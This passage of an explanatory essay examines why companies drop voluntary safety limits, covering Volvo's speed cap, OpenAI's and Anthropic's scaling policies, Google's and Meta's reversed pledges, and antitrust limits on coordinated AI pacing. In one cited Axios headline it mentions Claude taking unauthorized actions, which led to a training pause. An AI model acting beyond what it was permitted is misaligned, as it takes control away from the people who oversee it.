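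Volvo's 180 km/h cap still seems to apply. A Volvo Cars support page lists it as the top speed, and the page dates from after the ES90, an electric car introduced in 2025, went on sale. The page doesn't give a model year, so it doesn't show that every 2026 model has the limit.

Volvo doesn't appear to have published an estimate of the sales it lost because of the speed cap or the crashes the cap prevented. It sold 705,452 cars in 2019, fewer in the pandemic year of 2020, and a record of about 763,000 in 2024. The cap evidently did not ruin the company, but too much else changed in those years to isolate its effect on sales. A safety effect would be even harder to find, since few people outside Germany drive faster than 180 km/h.

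Volvo also had less to lose than its rivals. Murray points out that top speed has always sold cars, "though maybe not Volvos". Other carmakers were also adopting lower top speeds for their electric cars, because fast driving drains the battery and buyers of these cars care more about range than top speed. Overcoming air resistance takes nearly twice as much energy per kilometre at 180 km/h as at 130. When Murray was writing, Mercedes and others already limited some electric cars to about 180 km/h, and the electric Mini had a top speed of 150.

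### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

AI developers have tried to protect themselves by including provisions about their rivals in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when the company considers a model dangerous and what safeguards it then requires. OpenAI added in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

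OpenAI set four conditions for this adjustment. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards more protective, presumably more so than the rival's.

The argument for such a clause is that withholding a capability protects nobody if people can get it elsewhere. This is right when the rival's product is as good and as easy to obtain. But a second supplier can still add to the harm by reaching more people or making the capability easier to use.

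The third condition doesn't entirely solve this, because small increases add up. Suppose five developers relax their safeguards in turn, and each raises the overall risk by 5%, which it considers too little to be meaningful. Together they raise it by 28%. The fourth condition allows OpenAI to end up only slightly more careful than the least careful developer in the field.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the updated framework singled out this clause. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to the policy more generally, saying it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. In 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company has since become stricter in practice, as its delays that year show, and there is no public sign that it has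 used the clause.

### Anthropic stops promising to stop alone

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, went further than OpenAI's in committing the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

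Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which meant it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than about safety.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND, a research organisation, had found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

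Semafor reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the policy, if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

Anthropic still promises to hold back in some situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

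| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
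| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is both the most likely situation and the one in which a pause would set Anthropic back the most. Even with only four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of making a strong case for its safety, the chance that all four would do so is about 41%. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

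These promises may already matter. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model roughly as one that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met its threshold for such acceleration, based on expected rather than observed progress. But OpenAI is close behind, so Anthropic can hardly claim a clear lead. For the second promise to apply, it would need strong evidence about every serious competitor.

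In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and some conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Defenders reply that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if its rivals adopted nothing similar. The text did reserve that right, but Anthropic employees had told some of the critics that the pause was a firm commitment, and those critics had believed them.

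The critics have a good point about the timing. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would set a company back, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, though, that frameworks like Anthropic's became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and that the policy led its own staff to build better classifiers. So the pledge influenced its rivals while it lasted. Six weeks after dropping it, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, though no rule required it to.

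### Reversed pledges at Google and Meta

Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons lasted less than seven years. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. The company then published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

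On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. The company still promised human oversight and respect for international law. Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

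Google's competitors had already begun allowing military use of their models. OpenAI had dropped its general ban in January 2024, and by the end of that year both Meta and Anthropic were making models available to American defence agencies. Google's pledge therefore no longer kept AI out of the Pentagon, though it still kept Google's own engineers out of weapons work, as many of the protesters had asked.

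Meta gave up a capability it was already using. In November 2021 it announced that Facebook would stop recognising people in photos and delete the face templates of more than a billion users. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It had just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over face recognition in Illinois, so competition was hardly the main pressure. Meta kept the underlying software and did not rule out using it in future products.

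In 2024 Meta began testing face recognition again, this time to catch scam adverts that used celebrities' faces. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the company planned to let its smart glasses identify people, perhaps within the year. An internal document suggested launching while campaign groups were busy with other concerns. Meta said it was still considering its options. Civil liberties groups objected that people would no longer be anonymous in the street.

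Glasses that recognise faces would help a blind person know who has just walked in, but they would also help a stalker. In 2024 two Harvard students showed how little Meta could prevent by leaving face recognition out of its glasses. They connected a pair to a public face-search engine and found strangers' names and addresses. This took some skill, which a built-in feature would not require.

After deleting the templates, Meta still had the photos and the software, so it could have made new templates. The deletion looked like omission, the form of withholding that is hardest to undo, but people's protection depended on the company's decision, and its reasons for that decision changed.

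### Why rivals might agree, and what the law says

An agreement can help when each maker would accept a limit if the others did. Suppose two carmakers each earn 10 a year while both keep a cap. A maker that secretly breaks it earns 13 until the other notices. Then both drop the cap and earn 8, because they have paid for bigger engines and neither has gained customers.

Cheating therefore brings in an extra 3 a year at first and costs 2 a year after the rival notices. If the rival notices after one year, the losses cancel the gain in another 18 months. If it takes four years, they need another six years to do so. So agreements are more stable when cheating is easy to detect, which fits the survival of the speed limits in Japan and the collapse of the power ceiling. AI developers can test the safeguards on a rival's public model within days but can't see what the rival is training, so an agreement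 about releases would be much easier to police than one about research.

Anthropic calls for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", quoted in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused parts of their work in 2026, but neither had stopped altogether. It also reports that leading companies had signed a joint letter about pacing.

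The word "lawful" is there because competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids rivals to agree not to compete, and a safety motive does not automatically excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

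Carmakers have shown why courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors. BMW, Volkswagen and Daimler could have cleaned their cars' exhaust better than they did, but agreed not to compete over it. Transparency International's *German Car-Makers Colluding* reports that the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million, and that Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement. The 250 km/h limit also held back what engineers could build, but it kept cars slower rather than dirtier, and a competition authority has to be able to tell such cases apart.

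On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

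The subscribers will probably find it hard to win on public statements alone. American law allows companies to make similar decisions independently, even when each is watching the others, so a plaintiff needs evidence that they agreed. The companies also kept releasing new models that autumn. But defending a lawsuit is expensive, and the prospect of one may discourage companies from even discussing a dangerous capability with each other.

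An antitrust waiver would remove that worry but could also protect talks that had little to do with safety. The companies sell competing products, and a joint delay might help whichever one was behind. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption and would welcome guidance from regulators instead.

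In 2014 the US antitrust agencies issued guidance saying that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, as long as they didn't use the exchange to discuss matters such as prices. Similar guidance could cover information about jailbreaks, test methods and accidents. It would help less with an agreement to delay a product, which is much closer to what the law forbids. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers, so a company that followed it could still be sued.

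Neither a waiver nor guidance would bring in developers who don't want to join. Porsche undermined the German limit from outside the agreement, and importers did the same in Japan. An agreement among American AI companies would leave out the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models, who were only months behind. A government can make a limit compulsory for everyone who sells in its market, as Ontario did with trucks, without the makers' agreement. But people can download an open-weight model from abroad, so a national limit on AI is harder to enforce than one on trucks.
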